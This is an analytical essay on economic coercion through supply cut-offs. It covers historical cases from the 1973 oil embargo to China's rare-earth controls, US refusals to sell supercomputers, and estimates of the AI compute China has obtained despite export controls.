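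In the simplest model in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, every country expects the dominant one to exploit its position, so each subsidises its own alternative and blocks the dominant country's service entirely. All of them end up worse off than if nobody had used coercion or defended against it. The paper calls this result stark, and the model is a deliberately bare one of financial services. A country can build its own payment system much more easily than its own version of TSMC, so a complete break over chips would be slower and more expensive. The model also gives the dominant country a reason for restraint, because if it can bind itself to limit its threats, for example through an international organisation, other countries have less reason to build alternatives and it keeps more of its power.

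Farrell and Newman already saw signs of such a reaction in 2019. The American cut-off of the Chinese telecoms company ZTE had apparently led China's government to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman thought that allies could do more damage to American power than rivals could, because European countries already control some hubs or could build their own. The same applies to chips, since the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would be the most useful partners for anyone wanting a supply chain free of American control.

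### Denial does not need the buyer to give in

The discussion so far concerns coercion, which succeeds only if the buyer changes its behaviour. Denial can succeed without any concession, because its aim is to reduce the buyer's share. In terms of the earlier condition, the supplier refuses to sell whatever the buyer does, so p and q are both 1 and the buyer gains nothing by complying. The supplier therefore has no bargaining power, but it needs neither that nor a buyer who believes its promises. It still needs a concentrated supply that the buyer cannot quickly replace.

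Cutting off chips works better as denial than as coercion. Coercion works best when it hurts the buyer quickly, before the buyer can adapt or the supplier's government changes its mind. A total cut-off lasting three months, as long as the H20 ban, would reduce the hypothetical buyer's share only from 10% to about 8%. Over three years, the same cut-off would reduce it to below 1% if the buyer made no chips of its own. But a buyer that has seen one ban reversed might well wait for the next reversal.

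The power to deny a buyer compute by cutting off its chips therefore depends on the rest of the world continuing to add compute very fast. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. If growth fell to 30% a year, a buyer with 10% of the world's compute would still have almost half that share after three years, even if it made no chips. Slower growth would also give its own factories longer to catch up.

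The aims of coercion and denial also conflict. A supplier that wants to coerce a buyer has to keep selling, so that the buyer stays dependent and has something to lose, but denying the buyer a capability means ending sales, which gives the buyer a strong reason to build its own industry. American sales of the H200 face this problem, since every chip that keeps a Chinese company dependent also adds to the computing power that other US export controls are meant to limit.

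## Past cut-offs of oil, rare earths and chip materials

Governments cut off each other's supplies long before AI chips existed. Arab states cut off oil in 1973, China cut off rare earths in 2010, and Japan imposed milder restrictions on chip materials in 2019. China has cut off supplies twice more since 2023, once with metals and magnets and once with simple chips made by Nexperia, a Dutch company. Buyers usually adapted, but it took them years. Any gains for suppliers mostly came in the first weeks or months.

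### Arab oil, 1973–74

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and six days later President Nixon authorised arms deliveries to Israel. According to CSIS's *The Arab Oil Embargo*, Arab oil ministers agreed on 17 October to cut production by 5% and planned further cuts each month. They soon embargoed the United States and the Netherlands. They hoped that worried oil importers would press Israel to give up the territory it had captured in 1967.

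Arab producers pumped roughly a third of the world's oil in 1973. Their output in November was 4.4 million barrels a day lower than in September, a loss of about 7.5% of world production, and other countries replaced little of it. The price of oil roughly quadrupled, to about $12 a barrel.

It is hard to say how much of the price rise the embargo caused. *The Power of Oil* (Licklider, 1988) points out that only Arab states imposed embargoes, while OPEC, a wider group that included Iran, Nigeria and Venezuela, raised prices. American oil production had peaked and the dollar had lost value, so prices would probably have gone up anyway. But producers outside the Arab world faced the same economic conditions and did not cut production. The embargo's strongest supporters were the most militant governments, some of which had no oil to sell. The war therefore probably explains the timing and size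 of the cuts.

The embargo hurt its targets little more than it hurt anyone else. Oil from different countries is largely interchangeable, so the oil companies sent non-Arab oil to the embargoed countries and Arab oil elsewhere. The Dutch were among the targets but lost no more of their supply than their neighbours did. Resources for the Future's *Forty Years Later an Oil Crisis Retrospective* calls the embargo "a token gesture" for this reason. American price controls made things worse, because filling stations that could not raise their prices ran out of fuel. By one estimate, time spent queuing added 50% to the cost of petrol for city drivers in March 1974.

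Licklider compared the policies of the United States, the Netherlands, Britain, Canada and Japan on the Arab-Israeli conflict from 1967 to 1982 and concluded that the oil weapon had not changed them significantly. Japan depended most on Middle Eastern oil and came closest to giving in. The Arab states apparently wanted it to cut diplomatic and economic ties with Israel, send them military aid, and press the United States to change its policy. In late November Japan called on Israel to leave all the occupied territory and promised large sums of aid to the Middle East. It met none of the four demands, but the Arab states still declared it "friendly" on 25 December. Japan also seems to have broken many of its promises of aid.

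The embargo on the Dutch, however, stayed in place after they signed a European statement on 6 November that moved towards the Arab position. They then made no further offers, as one would expect of a buyer whose compliance had not restored its supply.

The embargo pushed the United States into diplomacy. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger spent months negotiating Israeli withdrawals, and most of the Arab ministers lifted the embargo in March 1974 while the talks continued. But the United States kept arming Israel, and the Strauss Center at the University of Texas judges that the embargo failed to change the U.S. stance.

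Licklider argues that the shortage put too little pressure on the leaders who made foreign policy. A cut-off works only if the buyer loses access to the good, the loss damages its economy, and the damage persuades its leaders to change course. A buyer can resist at any of these steps by finding other sellers, using substitutes, or convincing its people that the hardship is worth it.

How much the embargo hurt the producers is less clear than people often suggest. John Kemp, a Reuters analyst, calls the oil shocks of the 1970s disastrous for OPEC in the long term. High prices financed new oil fields in Alaska and the North Sea, while France and Japan built nuclear power stations. Oil-fired plants' share of American electricity generation fell from 17% in 1973 to 4% in 1985. Importing countries also set up the International Energy Agency and began holding emergency stocks.

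Pew Research Center's *U.S. share of global crude oil market is at its highest point* uses US government data to put OPEC's share of world production at 57.7% in 1973 and 27.9% in 1985. (Kemp gives 52% for 1973.) But the share was still 51% in 1979, and most of the fall came after the Iranian revolution had pushed prices up a second time, so the embargo can't be blamed for all of it. OPEC members' export revenue rose from $14 billion in 1970 to $265 billion in 1980, then fell to $72 billion in 1985. A government that cares mainly about the next five years might consider such gains worth the later losses.

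### Rare earths for Japan, 2010

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use, often in tiny amounts, in magnets, lighting, lasers and catalysts. According to *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025), China mined 98% of the world's supply in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72%, officially to fight illegal mining and pollution. On 7 September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats near islands that both countries claim. Japan detained the captain, and Japanese importers soon reported that their rare earths were stuck in Chinese ports.

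China denied that there was a ban, and some scholars also doubt it, as the title of one article, *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?*, suggests. Japanese customs figures show no clear pattern of falling imports. However, when Japan's trade ministry surveyed companies that October, all 31 respondents that traded in rare earths reported difficulties. *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi, 2018) reports that 45% had shipments stopped at Chinese customs and 35% said that customs had refused their licences. The import figures may also be weak evidence against a ban, because Japan needs so little by weight that smugglers could have covered much of the shortfall with part of one small ship's cargo. AI chips are also valuable for their size, which makes them tempting to smuggle.

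Japan released the captain days after the press reported the ban, but the stoppage lasted nearly two months, according to Ifri's *Rare Earths and the East China Sea* (2012). China made no progress on the islands, and Japan nationalised some of them in 2012. Vekasi therefore counts the episode as a failure. When tensions rose again in 2012, China did not stop shipments.

Between 2010 and 2011, rare-earth prices outside China rose far more than oil prices had, by a factor of 10 for terbium and 45 for cerium. China's export quotas, which applied to every country, explain this better than the stoppage to Japan.

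Buyers' first reaction made the rare-earth shortage worse. Companies with stockpiles refused to use them because they did not know when they could buy more. One Japanese firm had a year's supply of recyclable magnet waste, but its customers asked it to build up two years' supply instead of recycling it. New mines were much slower to add supply. The Australian company Lynas began producing at its Malaysian plant in 2013, and Japanese investors kept it in business. California's Mountain Pass mine reopened, then shut again when its owner went bankrupt.

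Using less of the rare earths helped most. Toyota, Honda, Hitachi and others announced plans as early as 2010 for products with fewer rare earths or none. Alfaro and colleagues collected the world's patents that mention rare earths and used a language model to pick out those for using the metals more efficiently or replacing them. Outside China, these patents surged after 2010 and increased more than patenting in general.

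They also compared industries that rely heavily on rare earths with others in the same country. For every standard deviation of extra reliance, annual export growth was 0.35 percentage points higher in 2010–18 relative to 2002–09. Makers of electric cars and wind turbines might have grown faster for other reasons, but exports from the same industries in China, which had plenty of rare earths, did not grow similarly.

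Their trade model helps explain why the effects of a cut-off can be large at first and then fade. If technology stays as it is, Chinese export taxes cause large losses abroad and a boom in China. Once companies have had time to invent ways round the shortage, other countries' losses almost disappear and China's gain becomes modest. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's formula for a buyer's loss treats the difficulty of replacing an input as fixed, whereas in the trade model, the harder an input is to replace, the more companies gain from inventing ways to use less of it. A supplier can therefore count on fixed technology if it wants a concession within weeks, but not if it wants to hold a buyer back for ten years.

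Coercion also seems to have led Japan to diversify its rare-earth suppliers more than the United States did, since the United States faced the same market but was not coerced. Vekasi measured how widely countries spread their rare-earth purchases, on a scale from 0 for a single supplier to 1 for many. Both countries started at about 0.2. Japan reached about 0.6, while the United States rose for a while and fell back to around 0.4.

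In 2014 the World Trade Organization ruled against China's rare-earth export quotas, and China dropped them the next year. This helped buyers but hurt the new mines outside China, which had counted on high prices. China now has about 60% of rare-earth mining and 90% of processing. Fifteen years of effort to diversify supply have removed much of its lead in mining but little of its lead in processing.

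### Japan's chip materials for South Korea, 2019

In July 2019 Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment of three materials to South Korea: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans silicon wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, which is used in folding phone screens. By common estimates, Japanese firms held about 90% of the world market for photoresist and polyimide and about 70% for hydrogen fluoride.

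Japan said it restricted exports of chip materials to South Korea because it was worried about lax handling of sensitive goods. Most observers saw the restrictions as a response to 2018 South Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the colonial period. Japan also took South Korea off its list of trusted trading partners in August 2019.

The threat looked serious because Samsung and SK Hynix made most of the world's memory chips. But Japan never stopped sales completely. It approved its first photoresist licence in August, and neither company had to halt production. Memory prices rose briefly. South Korean consumers boycotted Japanese beer and cars, and South Korea announced plans to spend 7.8 trillion won (about $6.5 billion) over seven years on developing its own materials and parts.

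The results differed a lot between materials. South Korean firms learned to purify hydrogen fluoride well enough for chipmaking. Between 2018 and 2020, South Korea's imports of it from Japan fell by more than four-fifths, and Japan's share of its total hydrogen fluoride imports fell from about two-fifths to about an eighth. Photoresist is much harder to copy, and South Korea kept buying most of it from Japan. A buyer under a chip cut-off should likewise expect quick success in the simpler parts of the supply chain and very little in the hardest ones.

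South Korea did not reverse the court rulings. In March 2023 a new president, Yoon Suk Yeol, offered to compensate the victims through a South Korean foundation, and Japan lifted the restrictions that month. Japan had got much of what it wanted, but the licensing requirements don't seem to have been the cause, since nearly four years had passed and Yoon had his own reasons for mending relations.

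### China's metals and magnets since 2023

The export licences that China began requiring for gallium in August 2023 also covered germanium, another metal that chipmakers use. China refines about 60% of the world's germanium. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its own chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. By then the prices of gallium and germanium outside China had roughly doubled. The price of antimony more than quadrupled between early 2024 and the spring of 2025.

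American buyers partly got around the ban. Imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico jumped, and much of that material had probably come from China.

The rare-earth controls of April 2025 had a much greater effect. China announced them two days after President Trump announced worldwide tariffs. They required licences to export seven rare earths and related magnets to any country. China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. The European price of dysprosium, which keeps magnets working at high temperatures, tripled within about a month, and Ford stopped work at a Chicago plant for a week.

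In June the two governments reached a deal, and shipments had largely recovered by August. In early July the United States lifted restrictions it had imposed weeks earlier on chip-design software. That month it also let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, a decision Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked to magnets.

In October China added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the list, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). It also claimed authority over goods that foreign companies make abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. At the end of the month he met President Xi in South Korea, and China agreed to suspend the October measures for a year. The United States halved one of its tariffs on Chinese goods and suspended a new rule that had extended Entity List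 restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms.

On 9 November 2026, a day before its one-year suspension of the new rare earth controls was due to end, China extended it until 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). On 24 November it also extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027 (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026).

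China suspended only some of its controls. It still bans sales of dual-use goods to American military users, and it has kept the April 2025 licences throughout. A Chinese trade researcher in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) described the later extension as a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". Global Rift called the rare-earth extension "a reminder of who holds the switch". Both could be right, because a two-month pause keeps trade flowing but leaves the United States facing the same threat again in January.

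It is too early to know how much market share China will lose because of this. The American response has been more expensive than the one in 2010. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in the company that now runs Mountain Pass and guaranteed it a minimum price. Without that guarantee, private investors would have been taking a large risk, given what happened to the previous owner, because China could bankrupt a new competitor just by selling freely again.

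### Nexperia, 2025

Nexperia makes diodes and transistors, simple chips that often cost a few cents each. A car can contain hundreds of them, and press reports put Nexperia's share of the market for these basic car chips at around 40%. Nexperia is based in the Netherlands but was owned by Wingtech, a Chinese company. It makes most of its wafers in Europe, but it sent about 70% of its output to China for packaging, mostly to a plant in Dongguan.

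On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia, because it feared that the company's Chinese owner, Wingtech, would move technology and production to China. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Carmakers did not have months of stock, and replacing even a simple chip meant testing and approving a substitute. By the end of the month Honda had stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut it in the United States and Canada, while brokers were asking many times the usual price for the chips.

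China began allowing exports for civilian use in early November, after Trump and Xi met. On 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order. China had got much of what it wanted in less than seven weeks, though a Dutch court's decision to suspend Nexperia's Chinese chief executive stayed in force. The dispute hurt the company, whose European side had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan and whose Chinese plant had started looking for wafers in China.

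Nexperia's chips were not advanced, and other firms could make them, but China still had leverage because carmakers ran out of chips before they could switch suppliers. Dominating one low-cost step, such as packaging, can be enough to exert pressure for a few weeks.

### Do markets always find a way round?

Many people think cut-offs are little cause for worry because buyers will find other sources or learn to do without. Human Progress, a website that promotes free markets, made this argument about China's April 2025 rare-earth controls, citing the 2010 cut-off as evidence that market forces, innovation and diversification can quickly undermine China's leverage.

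Buyers have adapted to past cut-offs at very different speeds. Oil companies rerouted cargoes within weeks in 1973, but rare-earth users needed years to adapt. South Korean chipmakers largely replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride but still depend on Japanese photoresist. The United States had known about its dependence on Chinese rare earths for fifteen years when China restricted exports in 2025, yet its carmakers ran short of magnets in less than two months.

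China also appears to have won concessions from the US through its export controls. The clearest example is the US decision to allow H20 chip sales again, and its suspension of the ownership rule in November appears to be another.

Nvidia had lobbied hard for the H20, so the decision might have been the same even if magnets had played no part. The two sides were also trading concessions, and China eased its own restrictions in return. Lutnick had an interest in presenting an unpopular decision as part of a good deal. Still, a cabinet member publicly linked the H20 decision to magnets, and it is hard to think of a better reason for the United States to drop several new controls so soon after adopting them.

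But the concessions were modest. Washington mostly gave up measures that were less than a year old, and it kept the main chip controls of 2022 and 2023, though it later loosened them for the H200. Japan released a fishing captain in 2010 and kept its claim to the islands. In 1973 the importers offered statements about the Middle East. None of these buyers gave up a policy it cared about deeply. Suppliers seem able to win concessions that a leader can grant with a signature.

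Withholding AI chips would probably be less effective than withholding magnets for winning concessions of this kind, because the buyer's existing chips would keep working. But buyers would take longer to end their dependence on the supplier. Rare-earth users could redesign their motors, while an AI developer that wants to keep up with its rivals has no obvious way to do without compute.

### The cases that nobody remembers

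These episodes are well known because they were dramatic, so they are a poor guide to how often dominant suppliers restrict sales. Brazil mines about nine-tenths of the world's niobium, a metal that strengthens steel, and South Africa mines about 70% of its platinum. Neither has a record of cutting off customers to win political disputes, so writers on economic coercion mention them far less often than the American grain embargo of 1980 or Russia's gas cuts to Europe.

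Even among actual restrictions, people remember the big ones. Oil & Gas Journal's *The oil weapon* reports that most experts think the Arab embargoes of 1956 and 1967 failed too. In September 2025 Taiwan, a leading chip producer, tried to coerce South Africa by announcing limits on chip exports to it, in a dispute over the status of Taiwan's office there. Taiwan suspended the limits within days, and few people outside the two countries noticed.

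A list of actual cut-offs is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out some of the most successful coercion. If a threat works, the supplier never has to carry it out, and the public may never hear of it.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps an inventory of export restrictions on industrial raw materials. It listed more than five times as many in 2020 as in 2009, and about a tenth of the trade in critical raw materials, by value, faced at least one. Export restrictions are therefore common, but the inventory is only limited evidence of how often governments use supply as a weapon. It combines taxes, quotas, licences and bans, and many of the governments wanted revenue or domestic processing jobs, as Indonesia did when it restricted exports of nickel ore.

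Economic sanctions are the other source of evidence. Licklider cites a list by the economists Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott of 103 cases between 1914 and 1984. A later edition counted 40 of 115 cases as successes, or 35%. The political scientist Robert Pape accepted only five of those 40, which would make the success rate about 4%. The gap comes largely from disagreement over how much credit to give sanctions when the sender also used force or the target had other reasons to give in, and the same question applies to the H20.

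Neither source gives the most important number for AI chips, which is the share of years in which a government that dominated an essential good cut off a buyer. Without it, the episodes here are better evidence of what happens after a cut-off than of how likely one is.

### The five episodes side by side

The price changes below include the effects of other factors besides the cut-offs. Most of the market shares are global and come from sources that count differently, so small differences between them mean little.

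| Episode | Supplier's share before | Size and length of the cut | Price effect | How buyers adjusted | Political result | Supplier's share later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab oil, 1973–74 | Arab states about a third; OPEC 52–58% | About 7.5% of world output; five months for the US embargo | Roughly fourfold | Rerouted cargoes, then stocks, nuclear power and new oil fields | Statements and US diplomacy; no major policy change | OPEC 51% in 1979, 28% in 1985 |
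| Rare earths, 2010 | 98% of mining | Second-half quota down 72%; shipments to Japan disrupted for nearly two months | 10- to 45-fold | Hoarding, then new mines and products that use less | Captain released; no gain on the islands | About 60% of mining, 90% of processing |
| Japan's chip materials, 2019 | About 90% of photoresist and polyimide, 70% of hydrogen fluoride | Case-by-case licences for almost four years | Brief rise in memory prices | Home-made hydrogen fluoride; continued imports of photoresist | South Korean compensation plan in 2023, probably for other reasons | Hydrogen fluoride: from two-fifths to an eighth of South Korean imports by 2020 |
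| China's metals and magnets, since 2023 | About 99% of gallium, 90% of rare-earth processing | Magnet exports down about three-quarters in May 2025; some licences still in force | Gallium doubled; dysprosium tripled in Europe | Imports through third countries; US state investment in mining | H20 sales, design software and ownership rule, all apparently in exchange | Too early to tell |
| Nexperia, 2025 | About 40% of basic car chips | Ban on exports from China for about five weeks | Many times the usual price from brokers | Production cuts and a search for other chips | Dutch order suspended; chief executive still out | Too early to tell |

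## Refusals to sell computers, from France in the 1960s to China since 2022

Computers, like AI chips, keep working after a cut-off, so the buyer loses only the chance to get better ones. Before 2022 the United States refused to sell some of its fastest computing hardware to France, India and China, each time to keep the buyer from using it to design weapons. All three governments responded by funding their own computers, and people often cite the results as proof that refusals create rivals.

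### France and the Control Data 6600

In 1964 the American company Control Data began delivering the 6600, then the world's fastest computer. France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, wanted one. The CEA did civil research but also designed the country's nuclear weapons, and France had tested its first atomic bomb in 1960.

American officials had received new instructions on France that April, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294*. Later that year, in his *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk explained that the United States should withhold anything that would significantly help France build an independent nuclear force, or that would make America look like a major partner in the effort, and take equal care not to withhold anything else. Rusk wanted to let France have 63 kilograms of enriched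 uranium, because a refusal would cause serious political trouble and only minor technical inconvenience. He was undecided about the computers, because he did not know whether blocking them would slow the French enough to justify interfering with trade.

According to Mounier-Kuhn's *Les supercalculateurs* (2013), Washington refused the licence in May 1965. In October 1966 the two governments reached a compromise that let the civil side of the CEA buy American supercomputers but kept the ban on its weapons division. The civil side got a 6600 a year later.

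In 1966 President de Gaulle's government also launched the Plan Calcul, a programme to create a French computer industry. Its reasons included the refusal and the American company General Electric's takeover of Bull, France's leading computer maker, in 1964. CII, the company the government created to carry out the plan, was to make medium-sized business computers rather than a replacement for the 6600, and its plans for a large machine stayed vague. By 1969 France had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any country except the United States. Control Data had installed 32 machines there, including seven from the 6600's family.

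CII never attracted many private customers. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the programme's archives, describes how a government that had meant to stay out of the business became its funder, entrepreneur and client. In 1976 the government merged CII into a company partly owned by the American firm Honeywell. France got neither a rival to IBM nor a showpiece machine, but the research institute that the government set up under the plan, now called Inria, is still important in computer science. Bull still builds supercomputers, mostly around processors that American companies design.

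It is hard to tell how much the refusal slowed France's weapons program. France tested its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968, more than eight years after its first atomic bomb, while China took less than three. But French leaders did not properly back the hydrogen bomb until 1966, and a tip from a foreign source helped the designers near the end, so the lack of the computer may explain very little of the delay.

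The weapons division tried again in the 1970s, this time to buy Control Data's next machine, the 7600. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in 1975 that IBM was complaining because officials had consistently told it that such sales were forbidden. Some officials hoped to trade the licence for a French signature on the Limited Test Ban Treaty or for stricter French rules on nuclear exports. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt thought one computer gave too little leverage to win either.

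The following year Kissinger recommended approval in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*. He wrote that a refusal might slow the French somewhat, but their programme was now too advanced for it to achieve much, and they could try combining several less powerful American computers they already owned. Chinese developers have been combining less powerful AI chips in a similar way since 2022.

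### A Cray for India and the PARAM 8000

In the mid-1980s India asked to buy an X-MP/24, a two-processor supercomputer from the American company Cray, for a research institute in Bangalore. American officials worried that Indian scientists would use it for nuclear weapons and missiles. They eventually approved a single-processor version for weather forecasting in New Delhi, with conditions on its use.

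The Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988 and gave it three years and about 300 million rupees to build a supercomputer. The resulting PARAM 8000 of 1991 divided its work among up to 256 small processors and could in theory perform about a billion operations a second, more than the Cray that India had asked for. But programmers had to rewrite their software to use it, and many programs ran far below that speed.

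The PARAM 8000's processors came from Inmos, a British company, so India had got round the refusal without learning to make processors, the hardest part of the machine. C-DAC sold a few machines, some of them abroad. Later PARAMs used American processors from Sun, IBM and Intel, and PARAM Siddhi-AI, introduced in 2020 as India's flagship AI supercomputer, runs on Nvidia chips. The PARAM 8000 was more than a showpiece, because C-DAC, a state laboratory, has kept assembling computers for more than thirty years, but India still depends on foreign chips.

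### Intel's processors and the Sunway TaihuLight

In 2015 China had the world's fastest supercomputer, the Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou, which used Intel processors. Its operators planned to roughly double its theoretical speed with newer ones. The US government refused Intel a licence to export them and added four Chinese institutions to the Entity List, including the university that had built the machine, because it believed their computers were helping to develop nuclear weapons.

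In June 2016 China introduced the Sunway TaihuLight, which used only Chinese-designed processors and was almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2 on the standard test. It was the world's fastest computer for two years. Work on it must have begun before the refusal, although many writers presented it as China's answer to the refusal. Little more than a year separated the two events, which is too short a time to design a new 260-core processor and build more than 40,000 of them into a working machine. The same family of processors had powered an earlier Chinese supercomputer in 2011.

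The ban had a clearer effect on Tianhe-2. The university designed its own accelerator chip to replace Intel's, and the upgraded machine appeared in the world rankings in 2018, two or three years later than planned. Without the ban, China would probably not have used a domestic accelerator in that machine.

Sunway's engineers went on to build a successor to the TaihuLight, but Sunway processors have sold very little outside state supercomputing centres. Their memory was slow relative to their computing speed, and the TaihuLight reached only about 0.3% of its theoretical peak on a test that depends heavily on moving data. Businesses kept buying Intel chips and, when they turned to AI, Nvidia chips.

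The governments of all three countries built their own machines within a few years, but none of the countries got a computer industry that could win customers without state orders. France, India and the Chinese supercomputer centres each wanted a few machines, so a state laboratory could supply them. Since 2022, Chinese AI companies have wanted millions of chips, which is a big enough market to support an industry if anyone in China can make them.

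### How much compute China has obtained

The controls that began in October 2022 have left China with much less compute than it wanted, but a good deal more than the United States intended. China's largest legal purchases were of chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts 790,000 A800s and H800s, which the United States banned in 2023. Their successor, the H20, added about 220,000 H100-equivalents before it was banned in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is roughly one and a half million chips, based on the H20's total processing performance (TPP).

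Buyers also obtained chips illegally. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China in this way by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations allege about 300,000. Much of the rest of the estimate depends on a guess at the share of cases that are detected, which Epoch AI assumed to be between 10% and 80%.

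Epoch AI also estimates that the alleged 300,000 equal about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which puts that total at about 1.2 million. Adding the median estimate for diverted chips gives China roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, somewhat less than a tenth of the world's stock. About a third of China's total had arrived in breach of the controls.

More recent figures suggest that the flow continued. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. That would run about a million H100s, and newer chips do more work for the same power. They also found at least $11 billion worth of the restricted chips in trade statistics for 2026, but they inferred that number from the average price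 of imported servers, some of which are ordinary.

China's domestic production of AI chips is hard to measure. CSIS projected that Huawei would make 1.9 million AI chips in 2024 and 2025 together, while the US Commerce Department expected only 200,000 in 2025. Part of the gap may come from counting unfinished chips, since Huawei lacked the memory to complete many of them. Some of the output also used silicon made in Taiwan. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, TSMC made nearly three million dies (the pieces of silicon inside the chips) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls.

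Nobody has published an equally careful estimate of rented compute, which Epoch AI leaves out, but the amount is clearly not trivial. Bresnick (2026) writes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that ByteDance and Alibaba train large language models in data centres outside China. In early 2025 the press reported that ByteDance planned to spend nearly $7 billion on AI infrastructure abroad that year, though the company disputed the reports.

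| Channel | Amount | Period | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchase, A800 and H800 | 790,000 chips | Until the 2023 ban | CSIS |
| Legal purchase, H20 | About 220,000 H100-equivalents | 2024 to April 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Diversion | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Until the end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Diversion | More than 1.5 gigawatts of chips | Until late 2026 | Nanos and colleagues |
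| Home production | From 200,000 chips in 2025 to 1.9 million over 2024–25 | 2024–25 | US Commerce Department; CSIS |
| Rental abroad | No good total | | |

Before the controls, China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. China now has less than 10% of the world's compute, even including diverted chips, which is a big fall. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because American cloud companies began spending enormous sums on AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. China also lost a market abroad because of the controls. Huawei's only known deal in 2025 to supply AI chips to another country was for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government retracted the announcement.

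### What Chinese developers say

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, has complained about access to chips more openly than anyone else in China. In 2024 he said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". After DeepSeek's R1 model became popular in early 2025, the company had to restrict access to it, presumably because it could not serve all its users. DeepSeek named compute as a constraint again in a technical paper that December. Wang Qi of Tencent Cloud said that a shortage could slow the adoption of AI by making it scarcer or more expensive.

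Although a company that has fallen behind has an obvious reason to blame its supplier, DeepSeek has been saying the same thing for years, including in papers for other researchers, and its conduct is consistent with that.

The media have also reported that up to 80% of China's AI chips were idle. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) suggests that state-owned firms bought chips, perhaps because the controls had convinced officials that compute was important, and then put them in badly run data centres that could not reliably serve AI models. If so, the best laboratories could still be desperately short of chips while provincial data centres left theirs unused.

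The effect on the models themselves has been small for the amount of hardware withheld. AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed improvement in Chinese models. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), which opposes the controls, accepts that a lack of compute has kept Chinese models some months behind American ones. It may matter more that Chinese companies cannot serve as many users or run as many experiments, but there is no good public measure of either.

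Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was more optimistic than the developers. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reports that he told President Xi in February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about domestic chip production. Huawei sells the alternative to Nvidia's chips, so Ren has as much reason to play down a shortage as Liang has to complain of one.

### Beijing turns down chips it may buy

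Since July 2025, the Chinese government has done more than the American government to keep Nvidia's permitted chips out of China. When the United States allowed H20 sales again, Chinese officials told companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it.

The same thing happened with the much better H200. The United States licensed sales to ten Chinese companies, but in January 2026 China told its customs agents to block the chips, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. In April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had not sold any. The two governments also set conflicting conditions. American regulators required Chinese buyers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing had told companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

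Beijing eased its block on imports slightly in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's American licence apparently covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), even though Chinese technology companies wanted them. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but Chinese customs treats it as outside the mainland, which may be partly why the chips ended up there.

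Since an H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, the chips in Hong Kong would have raised China's estimated stock at the end of 2025 by almost a third. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its main new AI chip, the Ascend 950PR, in 2026. That chip performs roughly half as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so the chips in the warehouses had more computing power than all the 950PRs Huawei planned to make that year.

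Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. She did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Spread over the stockpile of 600,000 chips, $2.4 billion would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of the usual price, so Nvidia must have counted most of those chips in another quarter or not yet counted them as sales.

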